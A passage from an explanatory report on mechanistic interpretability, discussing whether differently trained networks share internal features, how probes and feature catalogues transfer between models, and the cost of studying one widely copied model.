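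A feature can be a combination of neurons, so Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and tried changing the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered in both tests, and it stayed disordered when they used standard ReLU neurons.

The experiment compares training procedures, not seeds. People guided the Picbreeder search, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Having a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent, because an earlier study used Picbreeder's algorithm to reproduce set images without human guidance and got more bloated networks. The experiment shows that identical behaviour can come from very different internal organisation, but it doesn't show how often large models are organised badly.

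The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the model adds different things in different ways, but it could also have one way of adding and sometimes misread the numbers or the question. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training data could hide the fracture without removing it, in which case tests of behaviour can't show whether it is still there.

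Research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 gives more direct evidence, but Kumar and colleagues interpret it differently from Lindsey and colleagues. One path in the model estimates that the sum is around 92. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and together they give 95. Kumar and colleagues cite the rough estimate as an example of a model relying on a collection of heuristics instead of one correct method. Lindsey and colleagues see a division of labour, and report that the same addition features are active in very different contexts that also require adding. That reuse counts against fracture as Kumar and colleagues define it, because a fractured network would have separate machinery for each context, but it doesn't show that the model reuses its machinery everywhere.

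Comparing seeds wouldn't settle this disagreement. Every seed could produce the same disorderly patchwork, or each could produce a different but tidy solution.

### Which tools need models to agree?

For practical work, whether models agree matters for some uses of interpretability and hardly at all for others:

| Use | Does it need agreement between models? |
|---|---|
| Training a probe for one model and using it there | No |
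| Reusing that probe on another model | Yes, in the directions that the features occupy |
| Cataloguing the features of one model | No, but separate runs of the cataloguing tool should agree |
| Using one catalogue for many models | Yes, in the features |
| Applying lessons from small models to large ones | Yes, across sizes as well as seeds |
| Tracing or changing a computation in one model | No |
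| Predicting what a training procedure will produce | No, but it needs results from several seeds |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is positive, from a model's activations. The two small networks at the start of this report show why a probe trained on one network may not work on another. The activations for two inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the first network, and about (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41) in the second, which is the same pattern rotated. A probe that reads only the second neuron gives 0 and 2 in the first network, so it separates the inputs. In the second network it gives 1.41 for both, so it can't separate them, but a new probe that reads the first neuron works perfectly. Retraining a probe usually takes little compute, so a failed transfer is a minor problem if researchers have labelled examples and access to the new model's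 activations.

Agreement between models doesn't make a probe trustworthy, though, because a probe could find the same by-product in ten models even if none of them uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's difficulties that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

Feature catalogues take more work to make, so sharing them would save more of it. But they are only partly reliable even within one model, because sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find partly different features.

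Applying lessons from small models to large ones requires the most agreement between networks, because small and large models differ in more than their seeds. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a larger share of features that work across several human languages than a smaller, less capable model does. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how general the larger model's features are.

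Researchers can reuse a method on a new model even when findings from earlier models don't hold there. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used an 18-layer language model to develop their method for tracing computations, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has since released circuit-tracing tools for other researchers to use on other models. Each new model still has to be analyzed separately.

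Researchers don't need other models to work the same way to check one model for hidden goals or deception either, but they do need a fairly complete account of that model, which they don't yet have. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would probably miss important computations, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Copies share the cost of one study

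Studying networks individually is more practical than the brain view suggests, because developers can copy a deployed network exactly. A detailed map of one animal's brain doesn't fit the next animal, but a study of one network applies to all its identical copies. If a million copies are in use, 1,000 hours of study comes to 3.6 seconds per copy. Researchers can also record every activation, repeat an experiment from exactly the same state and undo any change, none of which is possible with a living brain.

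Exact copies of a model also share its faults, which makes a thorough study of a widely used model more valuable. But one study won't necessarily cover the whole model. When their method worked, Lindsey and colleagues needed one to two hours to see the overall picture for a single prompt, plus more time to validate it. At that rate, a thousand hours would cover at most a few hundred to a thousand prompts.

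Much of this work will carry over to a replacement model if networks share solutions. Otherwise, researchers will have to repeat it for each new model, but not for each copy of the same model.
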